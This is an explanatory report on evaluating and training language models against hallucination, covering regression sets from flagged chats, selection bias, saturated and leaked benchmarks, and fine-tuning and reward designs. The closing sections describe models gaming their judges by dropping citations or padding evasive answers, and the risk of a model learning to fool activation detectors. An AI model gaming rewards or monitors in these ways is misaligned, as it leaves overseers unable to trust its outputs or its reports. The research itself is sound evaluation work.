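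Questions that users ask but the tester left out cause a similar problem. If they make up a tenth of all use, and the 4.65% applies to the other nine-tenths, the true prevalence could range from about 4% to 14%.

Reweighting is hardest for failures found by automated search, because nobody knows how likely a user is to ask the questions it generates. A tester has to look for these errors in a random sample of real conversations.

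## Turning observed errors into tests

A random sample of real conversations shows how often a chatbot hallucinates, and each error in it can also become a test. Software engineers have long done this with bugs: after fixing one, they write a test that will fail if the bug returns, and they run it on every later version. This works less well for hallucinations, because the same model can answer a question wrongly one day and correctly the next, and the correct answer can also change.

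### From a conversation to a stored case

Suppose a visitor asks the library's chatbot when the Northside branch closes. It answers 8 p.m., although the page in its prompt lists 6 p.m., and the visitor clicks the thumbs-down button. To turn this error into a test, the library needs the whole conversation, the pages the search returned, and the model version. Without the pages, nobody could tell later whether the search or the model had failed.

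A thumbs-down doesn't prove the answer was wrong, since people also click it when an answer is too long or unwelcome. A librarian therefore checks the answer against the library's records before storing it. She also reads a random sample of conversations that nobody flagged, because visitors miss some errors.

The librarian then removes names, card numbers and other personal data, which can damage the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor on representative conversations, but OpenAI suspects that its software for removing personal data caused false alarms. For example, if such software replaces an author's name with a placeholder, a true statement about that author's books may look invented. She should reread the cleaned conversation to check that the correct answer still fits the question.

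The stored case might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The cleaned conversation and the pages in the prompt |
| Wrong answer | "Northside closes at 8 p.m." |
| Correct answer | 6 p.m., from the opening-hours page, checked November 3, 2026 |
| Rule for passing | Gives 6 p.m.; record an abstention separately |
| Error mode | Misstates a page in the prompt |
| Found through | User flag |
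| Failures on rerun | 7 of 10 |
| Check again | February 2027 |

The library can rerun the case with the stored pages, which tests the model, or with a live search, which tests the whole system. If it uses only the live search, a case may pass because someone rewrote the web page, even though the model would still misread the old version.

Open-source tools handle much of the record-keeping. Langfuse records each request as a trace, attaches users' ratings to it, and can queue traces for people to review. Reviewers can copy a trace into a dataset with the expected answer, and developers can run a new version on that dataset. Langfuse can also mask personal data before storing it, using a rule the developer writes. Promptfoo runs tests that developers define in a text file of questions and pass conditions. It can test one or more models and repeat each question several times. A condition can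 be an exact text or a written criterion that another model applies. With either tool, people still have to establish the correct answer and decide when to retire a case.

When a new version is ready, the library should compare it with the old one case by case. Suppose the new version passes 14 cases that the old one failed, and fails 6 that the old one passed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The library therefore can't rule out chance, though someone should still read the 6 new failures. This comparison is an exact McNemar test, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses for safety tests.

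### OpenAI's tests on real conversations

OpenAI describes its tests of each model in a system card. In its 2025 cards, it measured errors across ordinary ChatGPT use. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took prompts representative of real conversations and had a grading model with web access look for factual errors in the answers. The card's chart shows these results with web browsing switched on.

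| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Gpt-5-thinking gave nearly as many correct claims per response as o3, so brevity explains little of its improvement.

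The grader is the weak point. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with it on only 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed. That is plausible for a grader with web access, but 25% disagreement is high when the grader found errors in fewer than 13% of any model's claims.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 four months later, again used representative prompts. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law and current events. According to Aigazine, a news site that read the values off the new card's chart, the older GPT-5 Thinking had errors in 1.1% of its claims, down from the 4.5% reported earlier, and major errors in 7.3% of its responses, up from 4.8%. OpenAI notes that comparison values come from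 the latest version of each older model. The prompts or the grader may also have changed. Aigazine also reported that hallucinations had dropped by roughly 30% to 40%, but OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI scores each new answer on whether it contains any error and on whether it repeats the one the user flagged. For example, if a user flagged a wrong date for a treaty, a new model that gives the right date but invents a signatory has avoided the old error but still hallucinated. According to the card, error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

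OpenAI was already testing on flagged conversations in March 2026, when it published *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes the company's results for the next model. Later figures come from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, its announcement *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), its July card for GPT-5.6, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August ChatGPT update.

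| Model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Earlier models | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web search, 9.6% fewer without |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, responses 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, responses with an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
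| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, significantly fewer repeats |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, significantly fewer repeats |

Multiplying these reductions together would not give a valid long-term trend, because the comparison model, the unit and the use of web search vary from row to row. The phrase "23% more likely to be correct" can also mislead. Read literally, it would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since no model can exceed 100%. OpenAI may have meant that 23% fewer claims were false.

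The improvement per response in the same row is small because, as OpenAI explains, GPT-5.5 makes more claims in each answer. If a model makes 10 claims per answer and each has a 10% chance of being false, 65% of its answers contain an error. If the chance falls to 7.7% but the number of claims rises to 13, the share is still 65%.

For the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, repeats of the flagged error fell more than errors in general, possibly because the model made different errors in the same conversations. A developer who counted only repeats would have overestimated the improvement.

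OpenAI also has a method that comes closer to estimating prevalence. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took recent conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the results automatically. By July, it was drawing text-only conversations uniformly at random from users who let it use their data to improve its models. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite answers in its own conversations, then compared the rates of deceptive and other unwanted behavior in the new and original answers. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5. One category is fabricated facts, which OpenAI describes as very rare, though it says its automatic judge is less precise there. The method can therefore reveal a large change before release, but it doesn't yet give a reliable hallucination rate.

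### The selection trap

If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong purely at random, it will fail about 100 of 1,000 questions. If a tester saves those 100 questions and later reruns them on the same model, it will fail about 10. The model seems to have lost 90% of its errors, although nothing has changed. If the tester also reran the 900 questions it passed, the model would fail about 90 of them, for the same total of 100.

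Real failures are less random, since a model fails some questions nearly every time. If *r* is a question's probability of failure, the share of stored questions that an unchanged model will fail again is

(average of *r*²) / (average of *r*),

with both averages taken over all the original questions. Three sets of 1,000 questions, each with about 100 failures in the first run, give very different results.

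| Failure probabilities | Failures on rerun | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every question | 10 | 90% |
| 100% on 60 questions, 10% on 400, zero on the rest | 64 | 36% |
| 100% on 100 questions, zero on the rest | 100 | None |

The tester can't know which case applies without asking again. Repeating each failed question ten times before storing it separates persistent errors from occasional ones. A question with a 10% failure rate has less than a 0.2% chance of failing at least five of the ten reruns. But if the aim is to protect users, the tester shouldn't discard the occasional errors, because users encounter them too. In the middle row of the table, they make up 40 of the first 100 failures. The tester should instead store each case with its failure rate, and rerun the old version alongside the new one rather than assume that the old one would fail every stored question.

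Running both versions leaves another bias, because the questions still come from the old version's failures. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and each always fails 100 of the same 1,000 questions, but they have only 40 failures in common. The old version then fails all 100 questions in a set built from its own failures, while the new one fails 40. A set built from the new version's failures would reverse the result. If the tester combines both versions' failures, the set has 160 questions and each version fails 100 of them, which is fair to both. A third model would still look better than it is if the tester hadn't included its failures too, so the tester should draw cases from as many models as possible.

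OpenAI acknowledges this effect in another part of the Astra card. Older models did worse than Astra on a set of prompts meant to get around safety training, which OpenAI says is expected because attackers had designed them to defeat earlier models. The test on flagged conversations has a similar bias, since the flags came from users of earlier models.

Selection may have added to the gains OpenAI reports, but it probably isn't their main source. If it were, the gains should be larger on flagged conversations than on "high-stakes" prompts, which are difficult questions about medicine, law and finance that OpenAI doesn't describe as past failures. Instead, they are the same or smaller. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search, reduced hallucinations by 26.8% on high-stakes prompts and 22.5% on flagged ones. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it reports reductions of 52.5% and 37.3%. In August,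 according to OpenAI, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut error rates by over 60% on high-stakes prompts and about 30% on flagged ones, while Sol cut them by about 60% on both.

A fresh random sample of recent conversations avoids both biases, because nobody chose it for its failures. If the failure rate on the stored set falls from 80% to 40% while the rate in random samples stays at 3%, the developers have fixed known errors without making much difference to most users.

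A random sample needs many judged answers to detect a small improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 3% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 3,800 judged answers from each version. On a harder set, where the same proportional improvement lowers the rate from 50% to 33%, about 130 from each version are enough. OpenAI gives sensitivity over time as a reason for using difficult prompts. A team needs both the stored set and the random sample, but it can run the stored set on every version and the random sample less often.

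### How stored cases age

A case that every model passes no longer helps to compare them, and testers call a set made up mostly of such cases saturated. Suppose all recent models pass 450 of a set's 500 cases. Improving from 50% to 60% on the other 50 raises a model's overall score only from 95% to 96%.

OpenAI has retired or trimmed several saturated safety tests. In the GPT-5 card, it announced that it would stop publishing one that its recent models passed almost perfectly. For GPT-5.2, it trimmed another test by removing the examples that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, had handled safely. The same approach works for hallucinations, but it is better to drop a case from the headline score than to delete it, because a later version may fail it again and an occasional rerun takes little effort. Cases that every model fails also need checking, since the stored answer may be wrong.

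In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Most models scored lower on the new version, v1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions and not to a decline in the models. For example, a hypothetical model might get 3,600 of 6,000 questions right, get 1,200 wrong, and abstain on the rest. Its index, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, would be 40. Removing 1,000 questions it got right would leave it with 52% right and 24% wrong, lowering its index to 28. Its hallucination rate would stay at 50%, because that rate leaves out correct answers. Anyone plotting index scores over time therefore has to rerun the older models on the new version.

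A model may also pass because its training data contained the question and the answer, a problem known as leakage. Public questions are most at risk, and developers have a reason to do well on this test because it is one of nine in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. To check for leakage, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The correlation was *r* = 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

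The correlation alone would not rule out leakage, because *r* would be the same if every model had gained 10 points on the public questions. The average difference rules out a general advantage of that kind, but a modest advantage for a single model could still go unnoticed. With *r* = 0.991, scores typically deviate from the line by about 13% of their standard deviation, which would be 4 points if the standard deviation were 30. The check also covers only the models available when v1.1 came out, and later ones may have trained on the public questions.

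A company's private test cases become less useful if it trains its model on them or on similar cases. OpenAI says that its two tests of GPT-5.2 against hidden malicious instructions came from the same data as the training examples, so good scores don't show that the model can resist new attacks. For Astra, OpenAI used an attacking model that it had kept out of training to write half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test. A team that stores hallucinations should likewise set some cases aside before training on the rest, and it should keep similar cases on the same side of the split. If a question about Northside's closing time goes into training and a reworded copy goes into the test, a pass shows only that the model has learned that one fact.

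Correct answers also go out of date. If a test case stored in June 2026 lists Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, then from late July the correct answer, Andy Burnham, would be marked as a hallucination. If 10% of a test set's answers change each year and nobody updates them, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 90% a year later. Adding a date to the question, as in "Who was prime minister on June 1, 2026?", keeps the answer from changing, but the question no longer tests whether the model knows about recent events. The team has to regularly check the stored answers to questions about current facts.

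### Errors that users never flag

The number of flags for one kind of error depends on how often it occurs and how likely people are to notice and report it. Suppose the library's chatbot misstates closing times 100 times a month and invents details of local history 300 times. People who find the door locked have good reason to complain, so they flag a tenth of the wrong closing times, or 10. Few people check the history, so only 1% of the invented details get flagged, or 3. A regression set built from these flags would contain about three times as many closing-time errors as history errors, although the chatbot makes history errors three times as often.

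People are least likely to flag an error when they didn't already know the answer. They may also accept a false statement because it agrees with what they already believe. If a summary leaves out an important exception, a reader who hasn't seen the original has no reason to object. When a chatbot's output goes straight into another program, there may be no reader. One user quoted in Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say* wondered how often they had accepted wrong information without checking it.

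In Full Fact's test, Gemini miscalculated a figure for small-boat arrivals. An ordinary user would have had little reason to doubt the figure, but Full Fact's staff were checking every answer.

A random audit can show how many errors users don't flag. Suppose users flag 150 genuine errors in 100,000 conversations, one per conversation. Auditors check 2,000 conversations drawn at random and find errors in 60, or 3%. At that rate, about 3,000 of the 100,000 conversations would contain an error, so users flagged only about one in twenty. The 60 also show which kinds of error go unreported, and they belong in the regression set with a note that they came from the audit.

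Auditors who look up only the claims that seem doubtful will miss many of the errors that users missed. They should also look up a random sample of claims, however convincing those claims sound.

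## Turning observed errors into training

A regression set shows whether an old error has come back, but running it doesn't change the model. To change the model, developers fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small, specialized set of examples. This may correct only the errors in those examples, so that the model stops inventing authors for the imaginary metamaterials paper but still invents them for other imaginary papers.

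### Training on the failures themselves

Huang, Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models on errors that ProbeLLM had found. They mixed questions a model had failed with questions it had answered correctly, so that it wouldn't lose existing abilities. The model wrote eight answers to each question, GPT-5.2 gave each answer 1 point if correct and 0 otherwise, and training made the higher-scoring answers more probable. Scores on other error-prone questions from ProbeLLM improved as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 examples. Beyond that, the gains shrank and scores fell slightly, perhaps because many of the extra failures were near-repeats that made the model learn narrow patterns. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed stable.

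The experiment is weaker evidence that the repair extends beyond the probed cases. The test questions came from the same search, which produces many close variants, so some may resemble the training questions. The original model had also failed most of them, and scores on questions chosen for past failures improve somewhat on a rerun even without training. Finally, the reward was 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so the models had no incentive to abstain.

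A more direct method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply the correct answer and the software raises the probability of each token in that answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this on two small open models in *TruthRL*. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over the four sets when the prompts contained no documents.

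| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |

Training only on correct answers made both models give wrong answers more often. Most of the new errors were on questions the models had previously declined to answer, because the examples had taught them to answer every question. About a third of Llama's new errors were on questions it had previously answered correctly.

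Unfamiliar facts may add to the problem. Training a model to give an answer it has no basis for teaches it to assert things it doesn't know. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites Gekhman and colleagues (2024) and Kang and colleagues (2025) for the finding that fine-tuning on unfamiliar knowledge can increase hallucinations. The results from Wei and colleagues are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect, because the models also stopped abstaining entirely. The damage was smaller when the prompt included documents in which the model could often find the answer. Llama's wrong answers rose only from 54.1% to 58.9%, and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 41.1%.

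Later work therefore tends to train a model on its own best answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and kept the most accurate answer to each, as scored by VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and checks them with Google. After training, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used much the same method on Qwen3-8B, but the share of false claims fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. One difference is that Llama's training examples also taught it to reason before answering, which Qwen3 already did.

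### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to say when it can't answer a question. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, sorts the training questions by whether the model can answer them and uses "I don't know" as the correct reply to those it can't. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested, the model answers each question 256 times, and a question counts as unknown only if all 256 answers are wrong.

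Counting an answer as known if at least one of 256 attempts is correct is a lenient test. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of passing, so the method would usually train it to state that answer with no sign of doubt. The method also does this sorting before training and doesn't update it as the model changes.

On the four sets of factual questions, again without documents, R-Tuning cut Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. Llama lost more than a third of its right answers. The loss was larger on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The model that Wei and colleagues tested solved 83.0% of them before training, but after R-Tuning on CRAG it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. It had learned to say "I don't know" even in a subject it knew well. A test containing only unanswerable questions would have hidden this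 problem and made the model look excellent.

### Training on pairs of answers

Many prompts have no single correct answer to train on, but a judge can still say which of two answers is more accurate. In preference training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and a better and a worse one form a pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the model to reduce

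loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))]),

where *y*₊ is the better answer and *y*₋ the worse. π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ its probability under the original model, σ the function that squeezes a number to between 0 and 1, and β a constant. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Tian and colleagues (2023) and the FLAME project (2024) built such pairs with automatic factuality scores.

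The more accurate answer in a pair is often the shorter one, because it makes fewer claims, so the model may learn to write less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore paired only answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. They started from the Llama model they had already fine-tuned on its own answers and trained it on 3,700 pairs. The share of supported claims reached 67.8%, and the number of supported claims per answer was 25.7, slightly more than the original model's 23.5. But the answers were less helpful, and GPT-4o chose them over the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

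The pairs also become outdated, because they contain the model's earlier errors and it makes different ones as it learns. Wei and colleagues refreshed the pairs after each round. With documents in the prompt, Llama's rate of wrong answers fell from 48.7% after the first round to 31.7% after the third, then rose to 42.8% after the fourth.

### What a reward teaches

Reinforcement learning avoids stale examples because the judge scores new answers throughout training. The result depends heavily on how many points an abstention earns. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including an abstention, earns −1, as in the right-or-wrong reward that Wei and colleagues used for comparison. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 points on average and abstaining earns −1. As on most benchmarks, guessing therefore scores better on average than saying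 "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero.

TruthRL gives a reward of 0 for abstaining and leaves the other rewards unchanged. This applies the confidence-threshold rule for benchmarks to training, with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers. Answering now has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

The model doesn't need to calculate *p*. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model write several answers to a question, then subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. It also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change their signs. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. For example, a hard question might get one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, while an easy one might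 get five right, one wrong and two abstentions.

| Answer | Hard question, right-or-wrong reward | Hard question, three-valued reward | Easy question, three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.75 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Abstention | −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, an abstention never scores above average but a guess sometimes does, so the model gradually stops abstaining. Under the three-valued reward, the model becomes more likely to abstain when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, and less likely otherwise. The method works only if the model already abstains occasionally, since training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives.

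Other rewards teach a model to report its confidence. In RLCR, a 2026 method by Damani and colleagues that Wei and colleagues compare with their own, the model states a confidence *c* and earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² if it is right and −*c*² if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when *c* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then *p*², which is never negative, so the model has no reason to abstain.

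### Results with a three-valued reward

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and tested on all four sets of factual questions. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B with documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

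The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers. The three-valued reward produced about 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions, but also about 29 fewer wrong ones.

The change carried over to the three question sets that Llama hadn't trained on. On average, wrong answers there fell from 57.6% to 18.6%, and right answers rose from 34.0% to 40.3%. On GSM8K, right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and Llama abstained on only 2.7% of questions, so it had not learned to abstain on everything. All of these questions have short answers, so the results don't show how the training affects long reports or summaries.

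The training helped less and did more harm without documents. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. Llama 3.3 70B also gained less from the training than the 8B model. With documents, the 70B model's wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and its right answers stayed at about 51%. A current frontier model that already abstains fairly well might gain even less.

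Whether this much abstention is excessive depends on how harmful an error would be. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Qwen abstained 83% of the time and got 8.4% right after training with the three-valued reward. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, it got 22.8% right. A user who can check the answers might prefer the second model. But that model was right on only 24% of the questions it attempted, and at that accuracy, under the three-valued reward, abstaining earns a higher average score than answering.

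Developers can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* with Llama on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
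| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. If the models differ only in how confident they must be to answer, 63% of the withheld answers were right, which is between the two thresholds, as expected. The theory fits less well between 25% and 50%, where only 13% of the withheld answers were right. The model trained with the 25% threshold was therefore still making many guesses that its reward discouraged.

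A bad checker can ruin this kind of training. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to check answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. A likely reason is that the rule rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. If a checker recognizes only a share *s* of right answers, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right, *p*, is above 1/(2*s*). If *s* is below one half, abstaining has the higher expected reward even for a model that is always right.

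### One verdict for a whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues extended reinforcement learning to long answers with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They store up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. During training, the software picks the passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any.

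"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. If the reward were all that counted, the model would do best by abstaining from every question. What prevents this is a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training maximizes

average reward − β × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the original ones. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by *e*^(reward/β). Answers that earn 1 all grow by the same factor, so right answers and abstentions keep their original proportions while wrong answers nearly vanish. Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 70% and abstains 10%. The ideal model is right 67% of the time and abstains 33%. If the original is right only 1% of the time on another question and abstains 10%, the ideal model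 abstains 91% of the time. Real training only approximates this, but it shows how one reward can lead a model to answer some questions and abstain on others.

For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly because the model made fewer false ones. Incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5 per answer, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

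The drawback was clearer on short questions, where the trained model gave fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. On PopQA, which asks about facts of varying popularity, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and right ones from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and right ones from about 49% to 44%. When the instructions required an answer, the trained model did as well as the original on both sets. It had retained the facts and was mainly withholding answers that were likely to be wrong.

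Across ten tests of other abilities, including coding and mathematics, the average score was 61.6 before training and 62.2 after. This stability is partly because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any of these scores dropped by more than 10%. Using the same reward without that rule may give a worse result. When the penalty for drift was too weak, the model began writing short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything.

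### How reasoning training can erode refusal

The same reward problem arises when training isn't aimed at hallucination. Developers often improve reasoning by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models this way on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on questions with no answer. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in one human-written set before training and 8% afterward. The other models' refusal rates also dropped, in some cases almost to zero.

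In one test problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The researchers had deleted the detail that the numbers start at 1. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. This is consistent with the AbstentionBench results, in which training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by about a quarter.

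As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The same Qwen model then refused 85% of the problems in the human-written set. The change also carried over from mathematics to SelfAware, a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The model refused 99% of these, compared with 9% after ordinary training.

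The loss of accuracy in mathematics was usually small but not negligible. This model's score fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. A smaller mathematics model learned almost nothing when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and began to refuse reliably only at 30%. At 50%, most models lost accuracy on ordinary problems.

It is less clear that the models learned to recognize their own ignorance, as Shi and colleagues suggest. On a problem that has a solution, their reward gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the model's score, however little it knows. The training teaches the model to notice that a question is defective, which is a different skill from noticing that it doesn't know a painter's dates. The 99% on SelfAware also lacks a control, because Shi and colleagues didn't test refusal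 on factual questions that do have answers, and a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. Some of the training examples may have encouraged the model to refuse answerable questions, because only about 87% of the altered problems in a checked sample were properly unanswerable. Every problem also came with an instruction to say "I don't know" if necessary, which people seldom add in conversation.

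### Activation detectors as the reward

Checking long answers by web search is expensive when training requires hundreds of thousands of verdicts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaces the web search with activation detectors, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B with this method at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

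1. Gemma writes a long factual answer. One detector marks the passages that make checkable claims, and a second estimates whether each claim is hallucinated.
2. When the second detector raises an alarm, the software shows Gemma the claim in a separate prompt and asks whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Two more detectors score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. Prasad and colleagues had trained them to reproduce the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.
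4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. Gemma also has to write legibly and stay on topic to earn the reward.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

Most of the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations requires the detectors to keep running after training. The trained model on its own accounts for 10 percentage points, so a developer who uses it without the detectors should expect only a 10% reduction. Another 35 points come from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as Gemma writes it, which leads Gemma to write the rest more carefully. The remaining 13 come from the retracted or corrected claims themselves. To get the full reduction, the system also generates 32 responses to each alarm and uses the detectors to choose among them.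 Even without this training, Gemma hallucinated roughly 30% less when it received the alarms and inserted its own corrections.

That smaller improvement seems real, at least as judged by Gemini. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, so it did not improve by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which is about even. Most scores on standard benchmarks were unchanged, but the score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

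Training against a detector could spoil it, since the model could learn to produce activations that look truthful. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward detectors on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training could change the text that the copy read, but not how the copy processed it. After training, the reward detectors picked equally successful responses whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The detectors that raise the alarms had no part in the reward, and they still worked on the trained model: 85% of their alarms were right, and they caught 56% of the hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors might stop working with more training.

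The alarms still missed 44% of the hallucinations, and Gemma failed to fix or properly retract 42% of those they caught. In rare cases, repeated corrections also made an answer degenerate. The improvement may not extend to other kinds of text, because the training and test prompts both asked for long factual answers, and detectors trained on one form of text often do badly on another. Gemini also provided the verdicts for both training and evaluation, so any errors it tends to miss would be left out of both.

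### Satisfying the judge without becoming more truthful

Training increases any behavior the judge scores highly, even if the judge's designers didn't intend it. For example, HalluHard's judge skips claims without a citation, so a model that was trained to maximize its score could do so by leaving citations out.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this happen with a reward for accuracy. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of their model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim was true, and the question remained almost unanswered. Their final reward for a properly formatted answer has three terms:

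reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × *B*,

where *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number with support. *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 if not. The first term pays for accuracy, the second for detail and the third for relevance and general quality. The "+ 1" also discourages very short answers, since one correct claim out of one earns only 0.5 and 50 out of 50 earn 0.98. The table shows what happened to Llama 3.1 8B with different terms, on average over six sets of prompts.

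| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
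| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

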